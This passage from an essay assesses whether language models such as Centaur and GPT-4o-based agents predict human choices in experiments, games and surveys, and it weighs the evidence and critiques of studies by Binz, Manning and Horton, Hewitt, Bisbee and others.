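Some critics argue that predicting well does not make Centaur a model of cognition. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, argue that nobody has tested it severely, that simple changes to an experiment make it behave implausibly, and that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that the same training could fit data from an impossible psychology, such as one in which memories become easier to recall over time. They also note that the human participants never took the text versions of the experiments.

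In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), they argue that Centaur performs one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160. This is a fair description, and it counts against the idea that Centaur takes part in the experiments as a person would. It counts less against the idea that Centaur represents the person in the story, since a novelist also has the single task of continuing a story, and that can require a good understanding of many characters.

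Marcel Binz has defended Centaur with a different result. In one test, Centaur predicted moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy when people had made them, but only 35 per cent when an artificial player with matched statistics had. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition. The result suggests that Centaur's skill is specific to human patterns, but the model could have learned regularities in what people choose without capturing why they make those choices.

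Centaur has an advantage in predicting the next choice in familiar kinds of experiment, though the comparison made it look larger than it is. The evidence that it can stand in for participants is much weaker, since it failed to reproduce basic effects even in tasks it had trained on. Its success in new experiments is harder to judge. A useful baseline would be the score of a model trained only on sequences of choices, without any task descriptions. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

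A forecaster can also help researchers find a decision rule that isn't explicit in the model. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, this rule is simple enough for a researcher to work out what it implies if, for example, one expert becomes less reliable, and then test that on people.

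### Language models in games nobody has played

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, came closer to testing how people respond to new rules. They combined a language model with a theory of strategic thinking and tested the combination on games they had invented.

The study began with a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player will ask for 20. Someone who expects this will ask for 19, someone who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. Most of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students stopped after a few steps: 32 per cent asked for 17, 30 per cent for 18 and 12 per cent for 19. When GPT-4o was given only the rules, 87 per cent of its answers were 19.

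Manning and Horton wrote ten short instructions, most of which told GPT-4o how many steps ahead to think, and looked for the mixture that best matched the students. Nearly half the weight went to an agent that varied between one and three steps, and a third to one that varied between none and five. They measured the mismatch between the human choices $P$ and the simulated choices $Q$ as

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

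which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants of the game that the researchers had not used to choose the weights, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

Instructions with no relevant theory did badly. The best mixture of historical figures was mostly Julius Caesar, and it hardly improved the fit even in the original game. Ten agents, each told to always pick one number, could match the original data perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants. Like "always right" for the mouse, these instructions described what people had done but gave no basis for predicting what people would do if the game changed.

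For the main test, the researchers varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, and the rules for earning points and the bonus, which gave 883,320 different games. Some games rewarded cooperation and others competition. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random, recruited about three people to play each one, and analyzed the first moves of 4,249 people in 1,490 games. On average, the agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. They gave those choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that players reason to different depths. The researchers added the cognitive hierarchy comparison later but had registered their other comparisons in advance.

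The agents scored only 1.22 times as well as a forecaster that gave every option the same probability. Dividing 1.22 by the agents' ratios against Nash equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model and plain GPT-4o shows that all three did worse than this forecaster, scoring about 0.88, 0.82 and 0.79 times as well.

### How much the theory contributed

A forecast can be worse than guessing because it is too confident, even if it knows something useful. Take a game with ten options, in which 30 per cent of people choose the same one and the rest spread out evenly. Manning and Horton mixed most forecasts with 20 per cent random play, so a model that always picked the popular option would give it a probability of 0.82 and each other option 0.02. Compared with guessing, this model would score

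$$\frac{0.82^{0.3} \times 0.02^{0.7}}{0.1} \approx 0.61.$$

If the predictor instead gave the popular option 30 per cent and divided the rest equally, it would score 1.17. Its predictions would contain no more information about strategy than before, but they would correctly reflect how much people vary.

Some of the agents' improvement over plain GPT-4o may come from the variety in their answers. In the original game, GPT-4o gave almost everyone the same answer, while the mixture of agents contained several kinds of player, including one that chose among the lower numbers at random. A fairer test of the theory would compare the agents with plain GPT-4o with its answers spread out to match the variety in the students' choices. The researchers tried other amounts of random play, up to 30 per cent, and the agents stayed ahead, but that much randomness might not be enough to correct GPT-4o's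 overconfidence.

The agents' predictions reflected more than how varied people are. About 9 per cent of guesses would be right, but 24 per cent of people chose the option the agents rated most likely. The agents' top three options covered 53 per cent of choices, compared with slightly more than a quarter for guessing. But the agents did significantly better than guessing under only 7 of the 11 bonus rules.

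It is difficult to tell how much the instructions and the language model each contributed to the predictions, since each depended on the other. GPT-4o had to work out from the written rules what thinking two steps ahead meant in a particular game before an instruction to do so could produce a prediction. The cognitive hierarchy model needed no language model, but its figure for the average depth of reasoning came from earlier research and may not have suited these games. Running the 1,500 games with the Julius Caesar mixture and with instructions that only made GPT-4o's answers more varied would help to separate the contributions.

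Manning and Horton suggest that agents of this kind are less vulnerable to Lucas's critique, because they can read a new policy and work out a response. The experiment gives this limited support. It tested part of a decision rule, since the players and the agents read the same unfamiliar rules and the forecasts came before the researchers had seen anyone play. But each person made only one choice, with nothing to learn from and no earlier policy to compare it with. People responding to a new tax have habits and past experience, and can watch what others do.

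### Simulated answers to surveys and experiments

Many researchers want to predict the average effect of a message or a price, and don't need to know what each person will do. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

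This is impressive evidence that a language model can predict which treatments will have larger effects. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict how large those effects will be, because predictions that were all twice the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. Survey experiments also mostly measure what people say shortly after reading something, which may differ from what they do later.

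Matching the average doesn't guarantee that the simulated people resemble real ones. In another study from 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer political survey questions as Americans with specified characteristics. The average answers were close to those of real respondents, but individual answers varied too little, and the relations between people's characteristics and their answers were often wrong. GPT-4o's answers in the shekel game also varied too little. According to Manning and Horton, other researchers had tried giving language models demographic descriptions, and even training them further, but the models still strongly tended to ask for 19. These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

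George Gui and Olivier Toubia identified a problem that better models might not remove. When a researcher changes one detail in a prompt, such as the price of a drink, the change may also affect a language model's predictions about things the prompt doesn't mention. In ordinary text, a high price for one drink usually means that other drinks are expensive too. Suppose that 60 per cent of shoppers buy a drink at 2 dollars. At 3 dollars, 50 per cent buy it if rival drinks have also become more expensive, but only 30 per cent if they haven't. A prediction of 50 per cent is correct for the circumstances that usually accompany a price of 3 dollars, but it would mislead a shop planning to raise the price of that drink alone. The researcher can state in the prompt that the other prices stay the same, but also has to anticipate everything else the model might infer from the new price.
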